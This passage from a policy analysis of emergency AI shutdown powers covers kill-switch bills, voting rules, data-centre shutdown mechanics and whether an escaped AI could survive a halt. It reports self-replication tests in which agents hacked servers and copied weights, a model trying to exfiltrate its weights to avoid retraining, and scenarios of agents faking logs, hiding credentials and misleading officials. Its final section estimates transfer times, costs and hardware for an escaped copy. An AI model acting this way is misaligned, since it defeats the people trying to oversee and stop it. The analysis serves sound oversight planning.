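A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If the Secretary of Homeland Security consulted the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and then determined that an incident had occurred, he or she could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the weights and logs, warn its users as far as practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. It could petition against the order within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have five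 days to answer, and the petition would count as refused if no answer came. After that the company could go to a federal appeals court.

This procedure improves on the June letter. Officials from three parts of government would have to consult one another, Congress would get a report, and the company could appeal quickly without delaying the halt. The department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system or moving its users to an earlier version.

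The requirement that an incident must already have happened is fairly loose. Concealment counts even if nobody has been hurt, and almost any misbehaviour could count as pursuing an unintended goal. But a dangerous ability alone does not count, so if tests showed that a well-behaved model could copy itself to other companies' servers, the Secretary could do nothing until the model hid something or disobeyed. Fable 5 would not have qualified in June, because the worry was about what its users might do.

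All four kinds of incident must also happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and that OpenAI had not released the model involved. The government and the company could therefore dispute whether such an attack qualifies, possibly while the agents were still loose. The government could argue that it was not red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The company could answer that it was still "other structured testing", a phrase the bill does not define.

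It is also unclear whether the bill covers models that a company uses only internally. The $500 million that brings a company under the bill must come from "such technology". If that phrase refers to each model separately, an unreleased model is exempt because it has no customers. Fable 5, launched in June 2026, would also have been exempt until January 2027 because it earned nothing in 2025. If the phrase refers to all of a company's large models together, Anthropic and OpenAI are covered, and the Secretary could probably order them to stop an internal model. The sponsors could settle this by adding one sentence.

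The 15-day deadline for reports is too long for an emergency. In the opening example, the company would use up half of the 30 available days before the department even began deciding.

The bill's fines are also too weak to stop a company that puts profit first from defying an emergency order. The maximum is $20 million a day, and a company would face it only after notice and a hearing. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $184 million a day, so the maximum fine would take about 11% of it. However, the bill also lets the department ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, and directors who defied that order would risk penalties beyond fines.

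In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

### California's plan and Anthropic's draft

On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The experts published their recommendations two months later. Under these, state officials could order an immediate shutdown when a company refused to contain a dangerous system, and developers would have to demonstrate that they could carry one out, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

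A demonstration is very useful because a company that has never practised a shutdown doesn't know how long one takes. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) gives the recommended reporting times as 48 hours for most safety incidents and 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk, which are much shorter than those in the federal bill. Waiting for a company to refuse would take some time, but perhaps only hours if officials set a deadline, as they did on 12 June.

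Congress could weaken part of this. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would as introduced stop states from imposing new incident reporting, auditing and transparency duties on AI developers. One of its sponsors later proposed keeping stricter state laws but had not published new text by late November.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, would let the government block a model only after showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The company had complained in June that the order against it did not come from a transparent and fair statutory process, and a judge would certainly have wanted more than that letter contained. American judges can issue emergency orders within a day, so the hearing need not take long. But if an AI behaved well until it escaped, the government would have nothing to show the court and could not meet the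 standard of proof.

| Power | What has to happen first | When a court can review it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Officials see an unacceptable risk to national security | After the halt | In use, but legally doubtful |
| AI Kill Switch Act | One of four kinds of incident | After the halt | In committee in the House |
| California's plan | A company refuses to contain a dangerous system | For the legislature to settle | Recommendations; legislators can introduce bills from 7 December |
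| Anthropic's draft | A court accepts that catastrophe is imminent | Before the halt | A draft that the company has said it will revise |

The best system would probably combine Lieu and Moran's sequence of halting first and hearing the appeal afterward, California's reporting deadlines, and a trigger based on what a model can do. Even this would bind only companies under American jurisdiction.

### Deciding for the whole world

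No international body can order a single AI chip to stop. If governments created one, its speed would depend heavily on its voting rule.

Any of the three bodies that sign for Buterin's lock can start a halt by not signing, whereas most international bodies take no action until enough members agree to it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in an emergency the three bodies take 3, 10 and 40 days to conclude that a halt is necessary. Suppose also that each independently has a 70% chance of recognising a real danger in time and a 5% chance of mistaking any given false alarm for a real danger.

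| Rule | The bodies decide on | Chance of a halt if the danger is real | Chance of a halt in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must vote to halt | Day 40 | 34% | 0.01% |
| Two of the three must vote to halt | Day 10 | 78% | 0.7% |
| Permission lapses unless all three renew it | Day 3 | 97% | 14% |

The voting rule affects the outcome more than any likely improvement in the bodies' reliability. Even if each body became 90% reliable, a rule requiring a unanimous vote would still fail to trigger a halt in 27% of real emergencies. In practice, the bodies would read many of the same reports and make the same mistakes, so the results under different rules would be more similar.

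Governments could also authorize one person in advance to order a halt. A treaty gives the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) similar authority to declare an international health emergency after consulting a committee of experts. The WHO learned of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Its committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree, and the Director-General declared an emergency on 30 January. The declaration took 30 days even though the procedure was already in place, and it did not oblige any country to act. Giving one person the authority removes the need for a vote, but that person may still wait for the experts to agree.

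### Two halts that took minutes

People have stopped large systems much faster than that. American stock exchanges halt trading under a preset rule, so nobody has to hold a meeting to decide. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. On 9 March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the index reached the 7% limit about four minutes after the market opened.

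Stock-market circuit breakers work because they rely on a single public, undisputed number, the index, and because a false alarm stops trading for only 15 minutes. A pause on AI has no equivalent measure yet, and a false alarm would be more disruptive, although keeping the first halt short would reduce the disruption.

China's experience is less encouraging. In January 2016 its regulators introduced a similar rule: a 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time after less than half an hour, and the regulators suspended the rule that evening. The usual explanation is that investors who saw the limit approaching rushed to sell before trading stopped. Similarly, a developer who saw the trigger for a compute pause approaching might rush to finish a training run, and a misaligned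 AI would have good reason to copy itself elsewhere immediately. Keeping the triggers secret would reduce the rush but make it harder for companies and rival governments to trust them.

The grounding of American flights on 11 September 2001 depended on one person's decision. According to the 9/11 Commission, the first hijacked plane hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 am. An hour later, at about 9:45, shortly after another had hit the Pentagon, Ben Sliney, the national operations manager at the aviation authority's command centre, ordered every aircraft in the country to land at the nearest airport. It was his first day in the job, and nobody had ever given such an order. About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident, and the sky was clear of civilian flights soon after noon, about two and a half hours after the order.

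Sliney could not tell which planes were dangerous, so he ordered them all to land. Officials who could not tell which of several suspect AI models were affected would have the same reason for a full stop. But his decision was easier. One agency controlled the whole airspace and could reach almost every pilot by radio, the pilots wanted to land, and the evidence was on television. Most importantly, the planes could fly again later that week, so he was not committing anyone to a year without flying.

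Even so, Sliney's case supports giving the power to someone on duty. If he had first needed the consent of three governments, the planes would have stayed in the air much longer.

### Whether someone would abuse the switch

Whoever controls a global pause mechanism could threaten to stop the world's AI, which is a good reason to hesitate before building one. They might use that power to cripple a rival, reward friends or punish a critic.

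The June order shows how such suspicions arise. Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, and the government responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using them and labelling the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some people in the industry saw the export order that followed as more punishment. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the same administration, wrote that he couldn't tell whether it was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme hawkishness on security. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, which would be a fair reason for singling it out. But the government had published neither the order nor its evidence, so outsiders could not tell which explanation was right. A pause mechanism whose reasons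 were equally hard to check would lose public trust the first time anyone used it.

Buterin replies that nobody can use his switch against a single target. A president who wanted to hurt one company would have to stop the army's chips as well. This is a strong answer to the concern about favouritism, because no government could have used the switch to do what the Commerce Department did in June.

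An equal halt is a weaker answer to blackmail, because it would not affect every country equally. Judging by chip shipments since 2022, it would idle roughly seven times as much compute in the United States as in China, and almost none in most countries. A state with few chips but influence over one of the three bodies could have that body withhold its signature and then make demands. The lock is quick in an emergency because any one body can stop the chips, but this also makes the blackmail possible.

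One remedy is to make a halt easy to start and hard to prolong. A single body might be allowed to stop the chips for a week, two bodies for a month, and all three for a year. A blackmailer could then threaten only a week's disruption. With the invented figures above, a false alarm would still cause a halt 14% of the time, but a halt longer than a week less than 1% of the time. In a real emergency, the chance of at least a week's halt would be 97%, and the bodies could use that week to investigate before voting on a longer one. The lock could not enforce these limits, since it stops the chips whenever a signature is missing. The bodies would have to promise by treaty to sign again when they were outvoted.

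### Advice from the AI under suspicion

Officials deciding on a halt will rely on evidence that AI helped produce, as Hugging Face's investigators did. If the suspect model, or another that shares its faults, writes the summaries officials read, it can influence the decision unnoticed.

After 12 June, the government and Anthropic took 18 days to settle what to do about one report on one technique, even though both had capable experts. An AI trying to delay a halt might not have to lie much. It would only have to keep an argument like that going, perhaps by suggesting plausible new tests to each side.

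The voting rule also matters. Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of persuading any one of the three bodies that all is well. If all three must vote to halt, it has a 66% chance of persuading at least one, which is enough to prevent the halt. If permission lapses unless all three renew it, the AI must persuade every one, and its chance falls to 2.7%. However, the second rule would be much easier to exploit for an AI that wanted to discredit the switch by causing a needless halt, since it would only have to frighten one body.

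These odds assume that the AI must deceive each body separately. If all three rely on the same model to summarise the evidence, one deception is enough, and the AI's chance of preventing a halt under the lapsing rule rises from 2.7% to 30%. The bodies should therefore use different models and, for the most important facts, rely on people who have read the original logs.

Habit could weaken the lapsing rule even without deception. Three bodies that sign every week for five years will each have signed 260 times, nearly always with nothing to report, and by then a clerk or a program may be signing for them. The rule offers protection only while somebody who can refuse looks at the evidence each week. The bodies could have their own inspectors question a developer's engineers in person before each signature. They could also hold exercises in which the organisers falsify some of the briefings,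 to find out whether anyone refuses to sign.

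## Carrying out a halt order

When officials order a halt, somebody has to turn the machines off, because today's AI chips have no expiring licence that would stop them automatically. The order has to reach the people who control the software, accounts, buildings, cables and power lines, and they have to act on it.

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, who work with CSET, begin *AI Kill Switches* (2026) with refineries and chemical plants, which have standard systems for stopping a process when conditions become hazardous. AI has no single equivalent. The paper describes several "intervention levels", from the chips and their power supply up to the software through which an AI acts. Each level has an "intervention owner", the organisation with the technical ability to carry out the order, which is often not the developer. At the data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, for example, Amazon owns the building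 and Anthropic uses the chips.

An owner can act narrowly or broadly at any level, for instance by disconnecting one chip or the whole data centre. Whoever issues the order must therefore know where the danger comes from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, whom to call, and how to check that the action worked.

### From software to power lines

The quickest way to start is usually through the developer's own software, which can stop serving a model or cancel a training run without affecting anyone else's work. Anthropic needed less than five hours in June. OpenAI took about five days to stop the main model completely after learning in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It has since overhauled its response system, and an AI guard now monitors other models' reasoning. The goal, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*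 (2026), is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such procedures would be much faster than waiting for an engineer, but they depend on the guard being able to follow the other models' reasoning. The company can confirm from its logs whether the jobs have stopped, unless the AI can alter the logs.

Agents also need passwords, access tokens and cloud accounts. A cloud provider can cancel an account within minutes, and only the people and programs that share it lose service. Confirming that the agent has stopped is harder, because an absence of new log-ins could also mean that it is using an account nobody has listed.

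The data centre's operator has a cruder but more dependable method. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, calls a local cut-off technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." Many server rooms also have an emergency button that cuts mains and battery power together so that firefighters can enter safely. Pressing it stops every customer's machines in the room, but an inspector there can see that they are off.

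Cutting the data centre's network links would disconnect an agent that is attacking a hospital remotely, but the chips would keep running, so a training run inside the building could continue. Large data centres buy links from several carriers so that one severed cable doesn't take them offline, and officials would have to find all of those links. In a November 2025 RAND paper, Vermeer concluded that shutting down the internet worldwide could slow a rogue AI's spread, but would severely disrupt essential services and probably not work completely.

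Finally, a utility can disconnect a building from the grid in seconds by opening a circuit breaker. This is the least precise option because it cuts grid power to everything in the building. A meter at the substation will then read zero even if the chips are still running on backup power.

### An agent on rented hardware

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper by four political scientists from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, addresses what happens if the people at the easier levels refuse to act or can't. It arranges the possible responses in six steps, with cutting the power last because it is the most costly and least precise.

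| Rung | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect voluntarily and revoke credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has credentials nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on hardware outside the developer's control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, doesn't answer, or has lost control of its own systems |
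| 5. Force networks to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | Officials miss a link, or lack a suitable and tested legal power |
| 6. Disconnect it from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

The first two rungs already look weak. Colgan and colleagues see signs that agents in tests may be able to evade monitoring, and agents have used accounts their operators did not know about.

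In the main example, which is deliberately modest, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations, and runs it on rented hardware in a colocation data centre, a building where many companies rent space. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the model's developer no control over the finished agent or its hardware, so rung 3 fails.

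Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a full list of its access, and rung 2 fails as well. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees, and adapts faster than defenders do. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

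In that position, the building's operator could still switch off the firm's racks, but would be acting against a paying customer whose own records look clean. A careful manager would want a court order. (The firm would probably be too small for the AI Kill Switch Act to cover it.)

Colgan and colleagues think officials would turn to the grid only after the higher rungs had failed. Those rungs could fail because the developer won't act, because the developer can't act, because the AI has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or because people cannot agree quickly enough that they have lost control. These failures are linked, since a capable AI could deceive or coerce the people who would order the shutdown and so might bring about all four at once.

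The paper warns that if it became necessary to cut the power tomorrow, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". It identifies five failure modes, including the difficulty of finding the hardware, backup power, and several uncertainties about law and institutions. Finding the hardware is hard because the sites that could run a model are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train one.

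The legal obstacle is mainly that American electricity law wasn't written for cases where a building's power must be cut at once because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), authorities might eventually get a court order, but perhaps too late to keep an AI agent from copying itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues regard the courts as the realistic route when firms won't cooperate, and the grid as "at best a weak backstop". They also criticise current bills for concentrating on who should decide, with too little on how to carry out the decision.

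Texas passed a law in June 2025 telling regulators to set standards for disconnecting large power users, including data centres, in grid emergencies (Particle.news, *States and Grid Operators Advance Emergency Cutoffs for AI Data Centers*). Officials might not be able to use this power to halt a dangerous AI, since that is a different kind of emergency, but a halt would use the same switches and telephone numbers.

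The Brown study covers only American authority over sites that run models, and leaves out international coordination. It also assumes that the agent can't quickly re-establish itself on other computers, though it concedes that some agents seem able to. For a global pause, the most important limit is that the study's scenario is only moderately dangerous. Colgan and colleagues expect that people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a disaster that threatened civilisation. That seems right, but officials may not know on the first day whether the emergency is that serious, and a utility's lawyers will have even less information than officials do.

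### Why the lights stay on

Even if the law is clear, backup power makes a halt order harder to carry out. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres kept running after losing their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has an unusually high concentration of data centres, has had at least three such events since 2024.

At 7:56 am on 22 July 2026, part of a high-voltage line came loose on the grid that PJM runs in much of the eastern United States. The line's protection worked as intended, but nearby data centres reacted to the disturbance by switching to their own generators. About 3,000 megawatts (MW) of demand left the grid within half a minute. This raised the voltage, which caused a second, smaller group to disconnect about a minute later. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW and calls it the largest such event in its history. Events in July 2024 and February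 2025 had each involved about 1,500 MW.

The owners moved the load back to the grid within 30 minutes, according to Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026). In 2024 it took hours because many backup systems don't return to the grid automatically after a series of faults, as Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* explains. Backup power can last several days, as it did for data centres after a 2025 fire at a substation in the same area, according to Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*.

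If a utility disconnected a data centre, the site might keep running on backup power for days. The largest sites would struggle to last that long on diesel. A generator burns very roughly 0.27 litres for each kilowatt-hour, so a 500 MW site would need about 135,000 litres an hour, enough to fill four large tanker lorries. Police could stop the lorries, but a small site could run for days on the fuel in its tanks, and some very large ones have their own gas turbines. Other large sites have less backup. Microsoft has said that its large AI site in Atlanta has no generators for the AI chips.

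Officials therefore need to know how each building gets its power before they plan to cut it. They also need somebody inside the building. With someone there, the operator's own switch is a better tool than the utility's because it cuts the mains and the backup together.

### How many people have to act

Vermeer thinks local cut-offs would have been enough for the incidents so far, but he calls a worldwide cut-off "an almost impossible thing to do". It would be hard partly because so many buildings and companies would be involved.

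Epoch AI tracks 96 large AI data centres using satellite images, permits and other public records. Their computing equipment can draw 15.1 gigawatts (GW), and cooling and other overheads bring the sites' total capacity to 19.6 GW, well above New York City's peak demand. The five with the most compute, all in the United States, hold about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of the 42 million estimated above for the end of 2026.

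The rest is much more scattered. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the 86 sites on the list in September held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The number of sites needed for Buterin's two cuts depends on how large the unlisted sites are, so the table uses three guesses. The last is that the final tenth of the world's compute sits in server rooms with 1,000 H100-equivalents each.

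| Size of the sites not on the list | Sites for a 90% cut | Sites for a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|
| The same as those on it | 176 | 194 |
| A tenth as large | About 990 | About 1,160 |
| A tenth as large, then rooms of 1,000 | About 990 | About 4,800 |

About a thousand sites for the smaller cut and several thousand for the larger one seems more realistic than the first estimate, which is far too optimistic because satellites find the big sites first. Either figure could be off by a factor of two or three.

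A halt would require action from fewer companies than buildings. An order to the frontier developers alone would miss most of the world's AI compute (although Epoch AI thinks the top laboratories' share could grow a lot within a few years), so it makes more sense to address the companies that own the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of that compute at the end of 2025, so orders to these five companies could in principle stop most of it. If the next owners had 1% each, a 90% cut would take 19 more companies. If those after them had 0.1% each, a 99% cut would take another 90, or about 115 companies altogether.

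The company that owns the chips may not run the building. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner, wherever they are, and American companies often build abroad. One of the five largest sites by power is in Johor, Malaysia. A company's head office can tell its staff there to shut the site down, but if they refuse, only Malaysian authorities can send in the police.

Geographic concentration would make a halt easier to carry out than the number of sites suggests. AI data centres exist in just 33 countries, according to the Oxford research described in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, and most of the infrastructure is in a few of them. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* mapped 482 clusters with known locations, using data up to 2025, and put 77.6% of their computing power in the United States and 10.8% in China. If those shares still hold, the United States, China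 and a few other governments could deliver a 90% cut, but a 99% cut would need nearly all 33 countries.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of compute at about 11%, measured by electrical power, so a halt by everyone else would reach 89% at best. China's share of actual computing may be a little smaller, because Chinese chips do less work per watt. Either way, a 90% cut without China would leave almost no room for exemptions or mistakes elsewhere. The figures for China are also the least certain. According to Globaia's *The Build-out*, only three of the 86 sites were Chinese, because outsiders find it hard to verify more.

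Officials carrying out a halt order would need to know whom to contact, and draft rules written for an unrelated purpose may give them part of the list. The rules come from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North America's power grid, and would require the owners and operators of large computing sites to register. The threshold is 50 MW, for sites with a high-voltage connection. Officials would need another way to find sites below that threshold, which could still hold a lot of computing power. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre by compute, a site just under 50 MW could hold more than 50,000 H100-equivalents, enough to do the equivalent of GPT-4's training about 14 times in 100 days.

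Checking that sites had shut down would take longer than calling them to order the halt. Satellites can help check the largest sites, whose cooling equipment gives off a lot of heat, but inspectors would have to visit the smaller ones. If a hundred teams each inspected one site a day, a thousand sites would take ten days and 4,800 would take about seven weeks.

### What to switch off first

If every operator obeyed immediately, the grid would lose a lot of demand at once, and power stations can't cut their output as fast as computers can stop. On 22 July, a loss of about 4% of PJM's load raised the grid's frequency from 60 to 60.092 hertz, and operators needed nine minutes to restore the balance. PJM saw no significant effect on reliability. However, the 96 sites in Epoch AI's data typically use 60 to 80% of their capacity, or 12 to 16 GW, which is three to four times the July loss. They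 are spread over several grids, which makes a simultaneous shutdown less dangerous than it would be on one grid, but shutting down clusters like Northern Virginia's would still be a problem.

The remedy is for data centres to shut down in turns. Virginia's four main clusters of data centres can draw about 7,300 MW at most, and much of that is for ordinary computing. If operators switched off 500 MW every ten minutes, shutting down even the full amount would take about two and a half hours. This precaution would add little delay compared with the weeks that governments might spend deciding.

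But an AI that can see the shutdown coming could do a lot in two and a half hours, so operators should first cut the network links everywhere, which barely affects the grid, and then turn off the power in stages. Within each building, they should stop the chips while the cooling is still running and block the generators from restarting them. They should also preserve the weights and logs for investigators on disconnected disks. If officials suspect that the AI controls a building's management software, staff should operate the switches by hand.

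An abrupt stop could also damage equipment. Malik (2026) reports in *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* that rapid swings in demand are already wearing out batteries, generators and cooling systems. Some damage would be acceptable in a real emergency, but it matters more after a false alarm, when it could delay the return of services that hospitals are waiting for.

### Deciding who stays on

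Some services will need to keep running during a halt, and the list is growing. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core functioning of American critical infrastructure, faster than anyone is learning to manage the risks.

Exempting a hospital from a halt order is difficult because its AI probably runs on chips elsewhere. The hospital buys a service from a software company, which may rent a model from a developer, which rents chips from a cloud provider. The same chips may serve a law firm a second later. If nobody has traced that chain beforehand, the cloud provider can't tell which racks to spare and will have to keep everything running or turn everything off.

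Before any emergency, governments could ask essential services to identify the data centres they depend on, and have cloud companies move that work to a few designated data halls. The halls would need inspectors, because they would be obvious places for a cheating developer to hide a training run or for a misaligned AI to keep running. Exemptions from the halt should also expire after a week or two unless someone renews them. A power company's control room may need its AI immediately, while a bank can return to older fraud checks after a little preparation.

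A 90% cut would leave 10% of the world's compute running, including any that is exempt. If essential services keep 3% and inspectors miss another 3%, owners who refuse to comply can have no more than 4%. A 99% cut would leave only 1%, so the exemption for essential services alone would be three times the limit.

### Practising the halt

Leading AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are reportedly making contingency plans and running through scenarios in which an AI causes havoc (Tom's Hardware, *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*). Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, says companies that haven't decided on the right policies in advance "have no prayer". But talking through a scenario won't reveal practical problems, such as a night manager who has no key to the switch room.

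Grid operators learned from the accidents in Virginia that data centres disconnect from the grid during minor disturbances they should be able to withstand, and that one data centre's equipment had fed electricity back into the damaged line. A planned drill could uncover similar surprises when engineers are ready for them.

If every AI data centre shut down for a one-hour drill each year, the world would lose about 0.01% of its AI computing. A thousand sites would average roughly three drills a day, and operators could combine many of them with maintenance. Companies could begin by shutting down a single hall, with advance warning.

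Later drills should be unannounced. An official would telephone at three on a Sunday morning with a verified order, and an observer would record how long the site took to find someone with authority, cut the network, stop the chips and show that the backup generators had not started. The slowest times matter most. If 99% of a thousand sites comply within a day, nearly all the targeted compute is off, but ten sites are still running, and the dangerous model may be at one of them.

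Every drill should include turning the machines back on. An operator who has restarted a data centre several times will hesitate less when ordered to stop it, and officials will know how long hospitals and banks would have to wait for service to return after a false alarm.

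## Whether an escaped or distributed system could evade the halt

Shutdown drills test only the machines that officials know about. A copy of a misaligned AI on a computer they don't know about would keep running even if every data centre complied with the order within an hour.

To survive a halt, a system must have its weights, find hardware that the halt does not reach, pay for that hardware or steal access to it, and keep operating there until the halt ends, and it could fail at any of these.

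An agent can do a lot of damage without obtaining its weights. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on OpenAI's chips throughout, so halting those chips would have stopped them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk of "rogue deployments" inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A halt would reach an agent running without permission in its developer's own data centre.

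An AI with money can normally rent chips like any other customer. During a halt, most of the chips for rent are off and inspectors are watching the rest, so the system would need consumer machines, chips the inspectors had missed, or a host country that had refused to join.

Renting is also expensive. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of two rented H100s at $5 to $8 an hour. A model with a terabyte of weights needs about 16 H100s, so one copy would cost $40 to $64 an hour, or roughly $350,000 to $560,000 a year. The proceeds of a successful fraud could cover that at normal prices, but a halt that removed nine-tenths of the world's chips would push prices far higher. An escaped system could use stolen access for free, but only until the owner noticed.

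Keeping an escaped system running for a year or two would be harder than it may seem, because computers crash, owners reinstall their software and accounts expire. A system with no human helpers would have to detect which of its copies had stopped running and replace them while people were looking for it.

Suppose the weights have leaked, and a copy must find hardware, pay for it or steal access, and then keep running. If it has a 50% chance of success at each step, its chance of surviving the halt is 12.5%. But if 20 copies try independently, the chance that at least one survives is 93%. A single leak is enough to allow all of these attempts, so protecting the weights is worth a great deal of inconvenience.

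### Tests of self-replication

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024) described AI agents that acquire resources, multiply and evade shutdown, and found no decisive barrier to them doing this on a large scale. Its argument was about future agents, and it did not test any existing ones.

RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, tests the skills an AI would need to replicate itself: obtaining money and compute, getting weights out, installing a copy, and keeping access to the machine. With ten tries at each task, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks 11 of those groups, on which the best model's success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. Models did better at getting money and compute than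 at installing a copy or keeping access, and the institute thought them unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

A model's scores on separate skills can overstate its ability to combine them. A model with an 80% chance of completing each of five steps completes all five only 33% of the time. Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research therefore tested the whole sequence in 2026. They gave an agent one prompt and no further help. The agent had to break into a server through a flawed web application, copy a model's weights and supporting software onto the server, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

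| Model | Weights | Successful runs, leaving out refusals | Successful runs, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Closed | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open | 19% | 7% |
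| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 33% | 27% |

The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open Chinese model. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can install an AI on a computer it has broken into, not whether it could escape from Anthropic. Refusals offer some protection, but anyone who has a model's weights can train it not to refuse. Developers have also released stronger models since March.

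The servers were easy targets. Each had one simple flaw and no firewall or intrusion detection, and stored login details where a real company rarely would. The researchers also told the agent which server to attack. Air and colleagues think finding reachable, badly defended servers with suitable chips is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) cautions that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe does not establish the whole path. These tests provide good evidence about copying but little about whether an AI could find somewhere to copy itself to.

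Copies can make further copies. In one experiment, the researchers rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first. It broke into the second machine and started a copy there. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy on the third did the same to the fourth. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt.

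With the larger Qwen model, about 6% of attempts at a third step succeeded. If every copy made one attempt an hour at that rate, the number of copies would double about every 12 hours. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, and in that time one copy would become more than a million. In reality, the copies would run out of vulnerable servers with the right chips long before that, so the supply of such servers limits the spread much more than the speed of copying does.

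All these agents were following instructions. By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. But models can do something close to it in particular circumstances. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and others in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents stating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

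Companies have stopped treating replication as a warning sign in its own right. According to Air and colleagues, OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release, and Anthropic's 2026 policy dropped it from the abilities that require stronger safeguards. The timing is questionable because Anthropic's score on the replication test rose from 6% to 81% between models released nine months apart.

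### Moving and hosting a copy

Barnett gives one terabyte as the size of a top open model. That is 8 × 10¹² bits, which a 1 Gbit/s connection transfers in 8,000 seconds, or a little over two hours. The table also includes the larger Qwen model, at 119 GB, and a hypothetical 5 TB model, because outsiders don't know how large the closed models are.

| Connection | 119 GB | 1 TB | 5 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
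| 20 Mbit/s, a modest home upload speed | 13 hours | 4.6 days | 23 days |
| 100 Mbit/s | 2.6 hours | 22 hours | 4.6 days |
| 1 Gbit/s | 16 minutes | 2.2 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 Gbit/s, a fast server | 1.6 minutes | 13 minutes | 67 minutes |

Real transfers run somewhat slower, but a copy could still leave a well-connected data centre while officials were arranging a telephone call. Developers can slow the copying by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it had introduced such controls. At 10 Mbit/s, a terabyte would take 9.3 days to leave. But OpenAI's agents were loose on the internet for 11 days in July before anyone at the company noticed, so a limit helps only if somebody is also watching the traffic. Compressing the weights aggressively would shorten all these times, and Barnett cites research on doing this to make them easier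 to steal.

The copy then needs enough memory to run. A good gaming card has 24 GB, so matching the memory of 16 H100s would take 54 cards. An ordinary server with 1.5 TB of memory can also hold the model, without any AI chip. Buterin's lock would not affect such a server, but cutting the power to its building would.

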